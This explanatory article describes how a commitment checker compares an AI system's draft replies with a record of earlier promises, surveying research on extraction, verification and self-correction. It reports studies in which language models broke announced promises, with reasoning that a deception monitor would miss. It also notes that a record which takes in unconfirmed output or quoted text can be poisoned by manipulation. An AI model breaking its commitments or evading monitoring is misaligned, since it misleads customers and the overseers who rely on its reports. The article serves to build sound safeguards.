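# Checking an AI system's draft replies against its recorded commitments before they are sent

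## What a commitment check does before a reply is sent

A commitment check is a step in an AI system that compares each draft reply with a stored list of earlier promises and agreements before the reply is sent. If the two conflict, the system changes the reply. Companies use large language models (programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece) to answer customers, negotiate with suppliers and write to other programs, sometimes over weeks and across many separate conversations. In that time, a model can easily write a fluent reply that breaks an earlier promise, and the person receiving it may well have made plans based on that promise.

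The unsent reply is the draft, the stored list is the record, and the component that compares them is the checker. An invented case shows the three at work. A manufacturer uses an AI system to correspond with a business customer, and the record has three entries:

- C1: the unit price stays at 40 euros until 31 December.
- C2: delivery within five working days.
- C3: contact by email only.

In October the customer writes to ask about prices for the coming months. The model might produce any of these:

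- Draft A: "From 1 November the unit price is 43 euros."
- Draft B: "You will go on paying 40 euros a unit for the rest of the year."
- Draft C: "From 1 November an energy surcharge of 3 euros a unit applies."
- Draft D: "We agreed on 40 euros until December and ask you to release us from that."

Drafts A and C should not go out. Drafts B and D may.

### The loop

The model first writes a reply as it would without any check, and the system holds back this reply, draft A. The system then fetches the relevant commitments, which are those that the manufacturer owes this customer, that are in force on the dates in question, and that concern the subject. C1 meets these conditions. The system can easily fetch all the entries in a record of three, but it needs to be selective when there are hundreds. The checker, which may be the same model, another model or ordinary code, compares the draft with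 these commitments and returns a verdict, ideally with the number of any commitment the draft conflicts with and the conflicting words. If there is no conflict, the system sends the draft. Otherwise it returns the draft to the model with the reason, and the model writes a new version.

Then the comparison runs again on the new version, because a model that corrects one violation may introduce another. Suppose the model changes draft A to "The price stays at 40 euros, and our sales desk will phone you tomorrow to confirm." The new text respects C1 but breaks C3. The system also has to fetch commitments again, since its first search, for a draft about prices, might not have returned C3. Some drafts will fail several times, so the loop needs a limit on the number of rounds and a fallback when it reaches that limit, such as passing the draft to a human colleague.

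Many deployed systems already have a harm filter, which checks text for content such as threats, abuse, and instructions for weapons. It doesn't use the customer's history. Draft A would rightly pass any such filter, since it would be a good reply to a customer without a price agreement. The reply is wrong here only because this customer has a price agreement.

Checking a reply against documents is more similar to a commitment check and more easily confused with it. A document check compares the claims in a reply with reference material such as a price list or a policy page. Draft A could match the manufacturer's new price list exactly and still break C1.

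Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's chatbot while looking for a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot", and ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

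The Civil Resolution Tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a narrower ground than holding a company to its chatbot's promise, which is how people often describe the case. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep its statements accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on them. A commitment check would probably not have stopped the chatbot's reply, because Air Canada had not yet promised Moffatt anything that the reply could contradict. A check against the airline's own page would have stopped it. The record becomes useful after the 90-day statement has gone out, because a careful company would want that statement on file before a person or an AI system writes to the customer again.

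A third kind of check tests whether the system can keep a promise. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, studied replies such as "I will remind you tomorrow" from a chatbot that does not run again until the user writes. They found that four small open-weight models failed in this or a similar way in 45.9% of replies to follow-up requests when the models had no tools and no description of their own limits. Their remedy closely resembles the loop above. A checker examines the finished reply, and the same model rewrites it if the checker flags it. This cut the failure rate by 42.5 percentage points. However, the checker compares the reply with the system's tools, not with anything the system agreed to earlier. Draft A would pass, since nothing prevents a manufacturer from charging 43 euros.

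### Where the loop comes from

Two systems from 2022 contain parts of this design. Meta's Cicero played the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private messages and then move all at once. It generated candidate messages and ran them through a series of filters before sending any. Some filters were classifiers trained to detect nonsense, including messages that contradicted the earlier conversation or the state of the board. Another removed messages that did not fit the moves Cicero was planning. Cicero discarded the messages that failed rather than revising them. Constitutional AI, a training method from the company Anthropic, does include revision: a model writes a reply, criticises it against a written principle, and revises it. This happens during training, and the revised replies become training examples, so the finished model does not need to run the check when it talks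 to a user. The principles are also general and the same for everyone. A commitment check instead critiques each reply just before it is sent, using a list of commitments that differs from one customer to the next.

### What counts as a commitment

Long before language models, computer scientists developed a usable definition of commitment for programs from different makers that had to trade with one another. Because the programs could not inspect each other's intentions, the definition had to rest on what each had publicly undertaken. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation between a debtor, a creditor, a condition the debtor owes it to the creditor to bring about, and a surrounding group whose norms settle disputes. He left out time for simplicity. *Operational Specification of a Commitment-Based Agent Communication Language*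 (Fornara and Colombetti, 2002) added time and defined a commitment as a data object with a debtor, a creditor, a content, a condition that may have to come true first, and a state such as active, fulfilled or violated. The content must either hold throughout a specified time interval or come true at some point within it.

The example shows the difference between the modes. C1 must hold every day until 31 December, so a single invoice at 43 euros breaks it. One delivery at any time within the five days fulfils C2. Fornara and Colombetti also use a fixed price to illustrate the first mode, with the assertion that a product's price will be five dollars for a week.

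Tang and colleagues condense this older work into six parts: debtor, creditor, action, condition, time window and release. The three entries look like this when a builder fills in the parts:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debtor | manufacturer | manufacturer | manufacturer |
| Creditor | customer | customer | customer |
| Action | keep the unit price at 40 euros | deliver the goods | use email for all contact |
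| Condition | none | the customer has placed an order | none |
| Time window | until 31 December | five working days | no end date |
| Release | customer's consent | customer's consent | customer's consent |

Several cells contain guesses. The wording of C2 leaves open whether the five days run from the order or the payment, and C3 might lapse when the contract ends. A short note that two people understand can still lack facts that a checker needs.

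The last row matters for draft D, and the older accounts differ on it. For Fornara and Colombetti, only the creditor can cancel a commitment. For Singh, the creditor or the surrounding group can release the debtor, and the debtor can also cancel on its own if it follows the group's rules. Under Singh's scheme, the manufacturer might therefore be able to send something like draft A as a legitimate notice of cancellation if the contract gave it that right, which the stricter scheme would never allow. The release row in the table follows the stricter scheme, which seems the safer default for a machine that writes in a company's name. Where a contract does allow withdrawal, the record has to include the clause, or the checker will flag legitimate notices.

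The philosopher Charles Hamblin described a related idea in *Fallacies* (1970). In his account of dialogue, each speaker has a commitment store, which is a running list of the statements the speaker has made or accepted and has not withdrawn. The store is public and need not match what the speaker believes. This suits software well, because one can list what a language model has stated without settling what it believes.

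Hamblin's stores hold positions, whereas a contract consists mostly of things to do. Singh (2008), in *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments*, distinguishes dialectical commitments, which are stands on what is true, from practical commitments, which are promises to bring something about. His example is a price quote, which can be a claim about what a stock costs, a promise to sell at that price, or both. C1 is a practical commitment, but a draft that only describes the price can still conflict with it, so a checker has to compare across the two kinds.

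The record has to exist outside the model because, as Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) point out in *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, a language model has no explicit representation of its commitments that a verifier could rely on. Theirs is a position paper without experiments, but this point hardly needs them. An earlier promise may influence the next reply if the text of the conversation is still available to the model, but there is no entry for the promise that a second program could look up.

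### Contradiction, entailment and neutrality

Comparing a draft with a commitment means deciding how they are related, and researchers in natural language processing usually distinguish three relations. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Any other pair is neutral. Entailment may hold in one direction but not the other. For example, C1 entails that a unit will cost 40 euros on 15 November, but the price on that one day does not entail C1. Two sentences that entail each other are paraphrases.

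Most drafts neither confirm nor contradict most commitments. For example, "Your order left the warehouse this morning" has no bearing on a commitment about the unit price, so the checker should let it through.

Promises need a slightly wider notion of contradiction, because two undertakings can be impossible to carry out together even when neither denies the other. "We will ship all of November's orders together on the 30th" does not mention five working days. For an order placed on the 3rd, the manufacturer still cannot honour both. Singh states the requirement as a rule of logic. Write C(r, u) for a commitment to bring about u if r holds. Then

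C(r, u) → ¬C(r, ¬u)

or in words: whoever has a commitment to u under some condition has no commitment to the opposite of u under the same condition. Real companies break this rule whenever two departments promise different things. A commitment check is an attempt to keep it true of everything the system sends.

Draft A plainly contradicts u, the statement that "the unit price is 40 euros throughout the period to 31 December". In the older work, a statement also commits the speaker to its truth, so sending draft A would commit the manufacturer to both u and its opposite. This would not yet violate C1, because on Fornara and Colombetti's account a commitment is violated only when its content becomes false, which here would happen on 1 November. So there is still time to act on the conflict when the checker finds it in October.

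Draft B paraphrases C1, sharing almost no words with it except the number and the unit. A checker that flags Draft B raises a false alarm.

Draft C is harder to classify. Taken literally, it leaves the unit price at 40 euros and adds a separate item to the bill, so it looks neutral on the three-way scheme, but almost any customer would call it a breach. The two texts conflict only if we add a premise that neither contains, that a promise about the unit price covers everything the customer must pay per unit. Nieves and colleagues define contradiction in a way that allows for such premises. They combine the statements from the dialogue, the rules of the exchange and the properties the dialogue must satisfy into one set, and the dialogue fails if that set implies a contradiction. If the rules include the premise about surcharges, C1 and draft C contradict each other. However, someone has to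 write the premise down or rely on a language model to fill it in, and checkers are most likely to fail when a breach is phrased in new words.

Draft D does not contradict C1, though it looks like a contradiction because it mentions the agreed price and the wish to be rid of it. It affirms the agreement, if "until December" is taken as a loose way of giving the recorded date, and the rest is a request, which is neither true nor false. In Fornara and Colombetti's scheme, a request creates only a "precommitment", which the other side may accept or reject, so C1 stays active until the customer agrees. Blocking draft D would do real damage, because asking for a release is the honest way out of a promise that has become expensive.

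### How often models break commitments without a check

Checking drafts against recorded commitments is useful only if language models would otherwise break some of them. Two studies from 2026 suggest that they often do, although both put the models in situations fairly different from ordinary correspondence.

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces NCP-Bench, a test built from the plots of 100 films. One model narrates an interactive story, and a second plays a character who pushes against the plot, for instance by trying to skip ahead. Each story comes with a ledger of facts and a fixed set of commitments of three types: conditions that must stay true for a stretch of the story, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals that the player must reach. A third model checks each of the narrator's replies against the ledger and the commitments.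 If it finds a conflict, a second pass must confirm it, because such checkers sometimes raise false alarms. A confirmed conflict ends the run, with no revision of the reply.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six narrators, got through 20 turns without a conflict in 42% of its runs. Across the six models, between 24% and 54% of runs contained a conflict with a commitment, and between 40% and 68% contained a conflict with a recorded fact. The hostile player accounts for part of this. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, another of the six narrators, a cooperative player, the share of its runs with commitment conflicts fell from 26% to 9%, but the share with fact conflicts only fell from 60% to 56%. The fact conflicts are probably more worrying for a business correspondent, since customers seldom set out to derail a conversation.

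The measured conflict rate also depends on which model acts as the auditor. With three different auditors, the same narrator had commitment conflicts in 26%, 32% and 41% of runs. Human experts reviewed 100 results and disputed only four, which suggests that false alarms are rare. The review is weaker evidence about missed conflicts, because nearly all of those runs had ended in a flagged conflict.

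Better memory alone may not be enough. Adding a memory system to GPT-4o-mini reduced the share of runs with commitment conflicts from 26% to 4%, but most runs still ended in failure. Over the same runs, replies that ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%. The researchers suspect that the memory system summarises the player's actions too coarsely. The test design may also explain some of the increase. A run stops at its first confirmed conflict, so a narrator that avoids one sort of error has more time to make another.

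Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models on promises they had a reason to break. The models played six classic games from economics, such as one in which fishermen share a lake that collapses if they catch too much. Each player announces a move in public and then chooses a move in private. On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for a small Qwen model to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They departed 72.9% of the time when doing so would raise their own payoff without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it would raise their own payoff but hurt the group.

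These figures do not apply to a sales desk. The researchers wrote the announcements and assigned them to the models, told each model to maximise its payout, and set no penalty for breaking an announcement. A model that treats such an announcement as a formality is arguably playing the game as described. Shi and colleagues respond that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too, but they did not test this.

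Two details of the study matter more for designing a check than the headline rate. The prompt restated the announcement immediately before the model chose, and the model still broke its promise in these cases. Showing the model its record may therefore help, but it cannot replace a comparison afterwards. A judge model also rated the written reasoning behind 20,428 of the broken promises, and most of it showed little or no sign that the model had recognized it was breaking a promise. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for talk of deceiving someone would have missed most of these cases. In these games, a line of code comparing the chosen move with the announced one would have caught every case, since both were single words or numbers. Letters to customers are harder to check because they can't be compared with a commitment this simply.

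## Writing down commitments and keeping the record current

One-line entries such as "the unit price stays at 40 euros until 31 December" are enough to explain the loop, but they don't give a checker all the facts it needs. In October the system may have to judge a draft about an order that will arrive in January, and the sales manager who made the promise may already have left the company. The right verdict depends on what she wrote, to whom and about which product, and on whether the two sides have changed anything since.

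### What an entry contains

Suppose C1 goes back to an email from March, in which the sales manager wrote: "We will hold the P-20's unit price at 40 euros until 31 December." A full entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry for C1 |
|---|---|
| Quotation | "We will hold the P-20's unit price at 40 euros until 31 December." |
| Source | email of 12 March from the sales manager, third message in the thread |
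| Debtor | manufacturer |
| Creditor | customer |
| Action | keep the unit price at 40 euros on every day of the period |
| Condition | none |
| Dates | all orders with an order date from 12 March to 31 December |
| Scope | the P-20 only; all charges per unit except tax and freight |
| Status | active |
| Who may change it | the customer, by written consent |
| History | the customer accepted on 14 March; no earlier entry |

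Only the quotation and the source come straight from the correspondence. Most of the other rows involve interpretation. The sales manager did not say whether the date applies to orders or deliveries, and she did not mention surcharges. The entry records an interpretation of both points, so a person should confirm them with the customer before the system relies on them. If an interpretation later proves wrong, people can correct it against the quotation.

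The scope row also removes the difficulty with draft C, which adds an energy surcharge. When the record includes "all charges per unit except tax and freight", draft C contradicts C1 without the checker having to supply that premise.

Two more labels are worth borrowing from *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026), a program that scores conversations for consistency. It uses a language model to turn each turn of a conversation into triples of subject, relation and object, which it stores in a graph. One label marks each triple as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothesis. A commitment record would need more kinds than these, at least promises, offers and requests. The other label shows whether several values can hold at once. A product has one unit price on a given day, so a new price conflicts with the old one, whereas a customer can have several contact people. Without this label, a program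 can't tell whether a new delivery address replaces the old one or is an additional address.

### From message to entry

People rarely state a promise in one clear sentence. In a messier version of the March exchange, the customer asks, "Can you hold 40 euros on the P-20 until the end of December?" and the sales manager answers, "Yes, no problem. I'd expect next year to look similar."

An extractor, usually a language model with a detailed prompt, splits the answer into two statements and labels one a promise about this year and the other a guess about next year. It then fills in the fields for the promise, using the customer's question because the answer contains no price, product or date. Finally, it compares the result with the entries on file to see whether it is new, repeats an old entry or changes one.

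He, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Continuation*, ran a similar process on 20 long conversations. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted up to 20 short statements from each message, 53,222 in all. For each new statement, the program looked up at most 20 similar statements still in force and used one call to the model to check whether the new statement replaced any of them. It retired 18,696 statements, about 35%. These were statements of every kind, not only promises, but the share suggests how quickly a record goes out of date if nobody maintains it.

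Extraction takes extra computation. In another of their tests, it used roughly 16 tokens (the word fragments that models process) for every token of source text.

Each step can go wrong. If the extractor stores the guess about next year as a promise, the checker will block legitimate price rises from January on. The extractor can also mistake offers for promises. "We could do 38 euros if you took a thousand a month" isn't binding until the customer accepts, so the extractor should record it as "proposed", if at all.

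If the record omits a condition, the promise looks broader than it is. If the sales manager had added "as long as you order at least 500 a month" and the extractor dropped that clause, the manufacturer would end up charging 40 euros even to a customer who orders only 50 a month.

The extractor can also mistake who said something in an email thread. Most replies include the earlier messages below them, so a customer's hopeful "and that's 38 euros from January" can reach the extractor inside an email from the manufacturer. If the extractor attributes that line to the manufacturer, it records a promise the manufacturer never made, and a dishonest customer could cause this error on purpose.

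The most serious error is leaving a promise out of the record, because nobody may notice until the customer complains. A false entry usually comes to light when the checker blocks a good draft and somebody looks into it. A program that reads one message at a time is likely to miss a promise like "Yes, no problem", which depends on the request it answers. A simple protection, already ordinary business practice, is to send the customer a short list of what the two sides have agreed and ask for corrections.

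Even a correct entry can be useless if the program files it under the wrong name. Shil and Samui report that the most common practical failures in SKG-Eval came from fragmented extractions and ambiguous names. If one entry concerns "the P-20's unit price" and a later statement concerns "the piece rate", a program may never connect the two. SKG-Eval merges subjects whose names are close in meaning. When Shil and Samui removed this step, the correlation between SKG-Eval's scores and human ratings of whole conversations fell from 0.74 to 0.67.

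### Keeping the model's own text out

Updating the record automatically from everything the system writes can replace a correct commitment with an error. Suppose the checker misses draft A, the email goes out, and the extractor records its price of 43 euros as an update. Later drafts at 43 euros will then pass, and the checker will flag draft B, which keeps the original promise.

An unsent draft should therefore never enter the record. A sent reply is harder to handle because the customer may rely on it, as Moffatt relied on the airline's chatbot. A workable rule is for the system to file a sent reply at once as unconfirmed if it appears to add to what the manufacturer owes, and for a person to decide what to do about it. If the reply appears to reduce what the manufacturer owes, the existing entry stays unchanged until the customer agrees.

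When He and colleagues processed the 20 conversations, they applied part of this rule by not letting the assistant's statements retire the user's commitments. The same caution matters for security, because their guarantees assume that an attacker may control the draft but can't alter the record or the conversation that feeds it. If the record takes in the model's output without confirmation, anyone who can manipulate the model can also manipulate the record.

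SKG-Eval handles the problem by extracting triples from the assistant's replies but ignoring them in later comparisons if the turn scores below 0.40 out of 1. Under the published thresholds, however, a clear contradiction caps the score at exactly 0.40, so a contradictory reply that is otherwise fluent and relevant stays in use. In one of the worked examples, an assistant first claims that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The later reply scores 0.40, so the program would go on using its claim.

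### How a commitment changes or ends

In November the two sides might agree on a new price of 39 euros for orders from 1 December to the end of March. The new agreement supersedes the old one, so the system creates a new entry, C4, and marks C1 as "superseded", with the date and a link to C4. It should not delete C1 or overwrite the price, because orders from October still fall under the old agreement, and the system has to compare a draft about an October invoice with the old price of 40 euros.

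A release ends a commitment without replacing it. In Draft D, the system asks the customer for a release, and the customer does not grant one by staying silent. The customer may also grant only part of the request. If they write "Fine, but only for the November order", the system should record an exception for that order and keep C1 in force for the rest.

Nobody sends a message when a commitment expires, so a program has to work out expiry from the dates. It should usually use the date of the event in the draft, not the date the model writes the draft. On 20 December, the manufacturer can quote a higher price for January orders without breaking C1, but C1 still applies to a draft written on 10 January that corrects the invoice for a December order. A program that hides expired entries would let a wrong correction through.

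Two entries that look incompatible can both be valid. The manufacturer may have promised 40 euros for the P-20 and 55 euros for the P-30, or a different price to the customer's Polish subsidiary. If the newest statement about "the unit price" always replaces the older one, the system will lose a valid promise. It therefore has to compare what each entry covers before treating the new one as a replacement. If the coverage is unclear, it is safer to keep both entries active and ask.

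### Telling a revision from a contradiction

Shil and Samui illustrate the problem with a user who is launching a coffee brand with the slogan "Morning Spark: Fueling your day" and asks what audience it will attract. In the next turn, she asks the assistant to change the slogan to "Morning Spark: Relax and unwind", which she says works better for her decaf line. The graph now contains two conflicting slogans for one brand. A simple comparison might report a contradiction, although the assistant has only done what the user asked.

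SKG-Eval looks for signs of revision in the user's message, such as "please change the slogan". When it finds one, it puts the statement under revision into a set R and removes that set from the history H before comparing anything:

H′ = H \ R

The old slogan is in R, so the program doesn't compare the new slogan with it.

The filter lasts only one turn. The old slogan stays in the graph, so when a later message contains no sign of revision, R is empty and the old slogan is included in the comparison again. A commitment record instead needs to change the old statement's status in a way that lasts beyond the current turn.

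The filter also responds to the user's words whatever the subject. This works when the commitment is owed to the user. But a customer who owes payment within 30 days can't extend the deadline just by writing "change that to 60". In the slogan example, the mention of a decaf line makes it unclear whether the old slogan still applies to the ordinary coffee. If so, both slogans would be valid under different scopes.

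There is little evidence on how well the filter works. Shil and Samui wrote six conversations, each to test one mechanism. Their table of detection scores doesn't include revisions, though they list misread revisions among the program's failures.

### Following what each claim rests on

Changing the status of one entry may not be enough, because other statements can depend on it. Suppose the system told the customer in October that 100 units ordered in December would cost 4,000 euros. After C4 replaces C1, that figure is wrong, although nobody has withdrawn it.

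He and colleagues' verifier tracks such dependencies. A language model, the Interpreter, reads each utterance and assigns it one or more of eight operations. Ordinary code, the engine, then applies those operations to a map of the conversation. The examples below come from their paper, and most involve engineers looking for the cause of a system failure.

| Operation | Main effect on the map | Example |
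|---|---|---|
| Observe | adds a claim as "active" | "I see 401 errors." |
| Hypothesize | adds a possible explanation or proposal, with the claims it rests on | "Could be a retry loop." |
| Support | links a claim to new evidence | "Timing is consistent." |
| Undermine | adds an objection and lowers an active claim to "weakened" | "Wrong error code, 401, not 503." |
| Revise | changes a claim to "abandoned" | "It's reversed: A causes B." |
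| Expand awareness | adds a possibility that nobody had considered | "The DB alert is really Redis." |
| Resolve | changes a claim to "resolved", by agreement or by authority | "Confirmed: bug is line 42." |
| Question | puts an open question in a queue | "Why is traffic 3× normal?" |

The map also shows who has publicly committed to which claims, which objections attack which claims, and what each participant could know or believe. The check itself needs only the status labels and the links between claims. Let S be the set of records that are active or resolved, and let Dep\*(r) be record r together with everything it rests on, directly or through other records. A draft tied to record r passes only if

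Dep\*(r) ⊆ S

or in words: every record in the chain still stands. The engine starts at r, follows the links, and stops at the first record that is weakened or abandoned. A draft with no matching record fails too. No operation restores an abandoned record. If someone makes the same claim again, it enters as a new record with its own support.

#### A small retraction

One worked conversation concerns a team that wants to let several people edit a document at once. Alice, the product lead, decides to launch with a software library called Yjs running through a central server. She bases this decision on the design proposal and three assumptions: documents are short, people edit them in bursts, and a plan for long-running documents is still unconfirmed. Bob, an engineer, objects that the design will handle long-running documents badly, and his objection stays in the map.

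A week later the company confirms the plan. The engine searches backwards from the assumption that the plan is unconfirmed and finds only one record that depends on it, the decision. It reports the decision for re-evaluation but leaves its label unchanged, since losing an assumption does not by itself reverse a decision. The team had also ruled out building the software from scratch because of a six-week deadline. The deadline hasn't moved, so the engine doesn't report that conclusion for re-evaluation.

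Suppose a model drafts "We have decided to launch with Yjs on a central server", and the system links this to the decision. Once the assumption is marked as abandoned, the decision's chain contains a record outside S, so the draft fails. If the model instead writes "Yjs on a central server is the design to adopt", and the system links this to the design proposal, the draft passes, because the proposal rests on the short documents and the editing in bursts but not on the unconfirmed plan. Yet most readers would take the two sentences to mean nearly the same thing.

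He and colleagues prove that the engine accepts a draft exactly when everything in its chain still stands. The proof assumes that the system has already matched the draft to the correct record. Finding that record for a reworded draft is a separate problem.

Whether a draft to the manufacturer's customer passes can depend on which record the system matches it to. Draft B passes if the system matches it to C1. Draft A fails because no record supports a price of 43 euros. Draft C fails if the system finds no record for a surcharge, but passes if the system wrongly matches it to C1. The verifier requires the record to support a draft, which is stricter than requiring that the two don't conflict, so it could raise many false alarms in ordinary correspondence. For example, "Your order left the warehouse this morning" conflicts with nothing in the record but fails unless somebody has recorded the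 shipment.

The links for a promise should include only the conditions that both sides agreed to, because a promise still holds when the promisor's reasons for making it no longer apply. For example, the manufacturer may have agreed to C1 because energy was cheap in March. If the builder records cheap energy as something C1 rests on, every draft that honours C1 will fail the check once energy costs rise.

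#### What the tests found

The largest gains came on MemAB-FC, a test that presents a long stream of numbered facts and then asks for current values. Later facts replace 35–40% of those in the stream. He and colleagues compared their verifier with a standard method that retrieves the 50 facts most similar to the question, including outdated ones. Across five models, accuracy on questions that need a single fact rose from 0.46–0.95 with the standard method to 0.94–0.98 with the verifier. On questions that need a chain of facts, it rose from 0.04–0.13 to 0.64–0.74. The verifier's prompts averaged 97–174 tokens, compared with 753–811 for the standard method and up to 114,500 when the model received the full stream.

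To help explain the gains, He and colleagues ran a control experiment that kept the standard retrieval method but let it search only the facts that were still current. With GPT-4o-mini, this alone raised single-fact accuracy from 0.71 to 0.98, so an accurate status field accounts for nearly all the gain on simple questions. Accuracy on chains rose only from 0.07 to 0.23, and following the links raised it to 0.72.

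Those results depend on favourable conditions. The program received the updates in structured form and could settle every conflict by keeping the fact with the higher number. When GPT-4o extracted the updates from the raw text instead, accuracy changed by at most 1.5 percentage points, but He and colleagues tested this on only the two shorter streams and with only three of the five models. The rule would not work for the manufacturer's correspondence, because a mistaken email in October would override the promise from March.

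Gains were smaller in the 20 open-ended conversations, where GPT-4o extracted everything. On questions whose evidence had later changed, the verifier scored 0.249 out of 1 and the standard method scored 0.202. The two scored about the same when the evidence hadn't changed. All these tests measure how well a model answers questions with the map's help, not how many bad drafts the check would stop or how many good ones it would block.

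In 64 test cases where the map's links were correct, the engine found every conclusion affected by a retraction and no others. The main risk is that the Interpreter makes mistakes. He and colleagues tested four models on a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers, giving them definitions, examples and regular summaries of the map. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall, with exactly the right operations in 63% of turns. On the four most important turns, where a claim changed status or a new possibility entered the discussion, Claude Sonnet 4 was exactly right 30% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-4o.

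Exact agreement is a strict measure, since missing one label out of two counts as a failure. Results on the important turns were better in a second scripted conversation, and newer models may do better than the ones tested, which date from 2024 and 2025. But if the Interpreter misses a revision, the old claim stays active and the engine will keep accepting drafts that depend on it.

Performance is much better when edits are explicit. On a logic test in which the text states each change directly, GPT-4o issued a removal in 4,355 of the 4,361 steps that required one. A builder can use this by having the system ask "Does this replace our agreement of 12 March?" whenever a message might change an entry, rather than inferring the answer from the message's tone.

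### How people handle a change to a stored list

If a person is to confirm changes, how the system presents them matters. In *Semantic Commit*, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) built an interface for lists of requirements and preferences that an AI system consults, such as design notes for a game or facts about a user's finances. The user enters a new item, then chooses between two buttons. One only highlights the existing items that may conflict with it. The other also rewrites items to fit the new one, and the user can accept or reverse each rewrite.

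Twelve people used this interface and ChatGPT's Canvas, a document editor with an AI assistant. With each tool, they had to fit three new pieces of information into a list of 30 items. Six always checked for conflicts before changing anything, and all but one of these six then made only local edits. Five others always asked for the changes first and reviewed them afterwards. Nine of the twelve said that the new interface gave them more control, and workload did not differ significantly between the tools.

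The results with Canvas show why the check should come first. Canvas failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of these the participants accepted the result without looking further. In eight other cases it replaced or heavily rewrote the whole document. The study is small, and it can't show which feature helped because the tools differed in several ways, including coloured highlights and explanations for each conflict.

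Nine people who tried earlier versions in two pilot studies preferred false alarms to misses, because they could dismiss a false alarm at a glance but saw a missed conflict as catastrophic. However, the highlights sometimes drew their attention entirely away from the unmarked items, so people may be less likely to find a conflict the system missed.

Participants in this study were free to change the lists they edited, but an employee editing the manufacturer's record doesn't have that freedom, because the customer has a say in C1. The button that only highlights conflicts would suit such a record well. Before anyone approves the price of 39 euros, it could show that C1 and the October quotation of 4,000 euros are both affected. The button that rewrites items in place would be unsuitable because it could replace the wording of a promise that the customer still holds.

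## Choosing who performs the check and at what moment

Some component has to compare each draft with the record, and a builder can arrange this in three ways. The model can make the comparison in its reasoning, the working text that many current models write before a reply. The system can send the finished draft and the relevant entries back to the same model and ask whether they conflict. Or the system can send the draft and entries to a separate model or to ordinary code.

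| | Within the model's reasoning | Second call to the same model | Separate model or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | some extra reasoning text | one short extra call | almost nothing for code, up to a full extra call for a large model |
| Delay | the reply starts a little later | a short call after the draft is complete | the same, or less for code and small models |
| Independence of errors | lowest | better if the call opens a new conversation | depends on how alike the two models are |
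| What an outsider can audit | the reasoning, if the provider shows it | the exact input and the verdict | the same, plus the rule itself if the checker is code |

A second call usually adds little time or expense, because language models read faster and more cheaply than they write, and the checker reads perhaps a page and writes only a line or two. It is harder to know whether the checker will detect an error the writer has just made, and whether anyone can tell afterwards that the check was done.

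### Whether models can find their own mistakes

Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether models can correct their own answers. That year, Huang and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues traced this failure to difficulty finding the errors. In a 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues argued that the field had used impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons that overstated how well self-correction works. In some apparent successes, researchers had used the right answers to guide the correction.

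More recent results suggest that whether self-correction helps depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026), five models revisited their own answers with no outside help. One task was to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause of a logical formula, where a solution is hard to find but easy to verify. On this task, the second look removed about 66% of the errors on average and spoiled a correct answer in at most 2.1% of problems. On two sets of harder reasoning and knowledge questions, models spoiled up to 13.25%.

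Comparing draft A with C1 is closer to the tasks that are easy to verify, since the checker has a price, a date and a product to look for. Checking draft C, the surcharge, is closer to those tasks only if the entry's scope covers surcharges. Stav and colleagues did not test letters or other open-ended writing, so applying their findings here is an extrapolation.

The strongest models tested gained least from a second look, partly because they had fewer errors left to fix. Their errors may also be deeper. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes this to explain why weaker models such as GPT-3.5 corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. A capable writer may therefore be a poor judge of the few mistakes it still makes.

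Part of the difficulty has nothing to do with knowledge. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and measured how often the model still reached the right answer:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error ÷ success after the user's error)

Across 14 open-source models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. At that level, a model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in a user's message corrects only about 28 of the same errors in its own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct their errors but did not start doing so on their own.

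Those errors were planted. When Tsui used mistakes that models had actually made and failed to correct, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, even when the mistakes appeared to come from someone else. Changing where the text appears helps, but the model may not know that some of its statements are wrong. A record supplies some of that missing knowledge, which is one reason to expect better results from a commitment check.

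### The same model in a new conversation

A second call can continue the conversation in which the model wrote the draft, or start a new one that presents the draft as material to assess. Switching between the two takes a few lines of code but has a large effect on the verdict.

In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write software fixes and then rate them from 0 to 10, with hidden tests deciding which fixes worked. They measured how well the ratings separated good fixes from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ratings scored 0.89 when given in the same reply as the fix, 0.92 when given in the next turn, and 0.99 when the same model saw the fix in a new conversation. The models had inflated their ratings mainly for the bad fixes, which are the ones a check is meant to catch.

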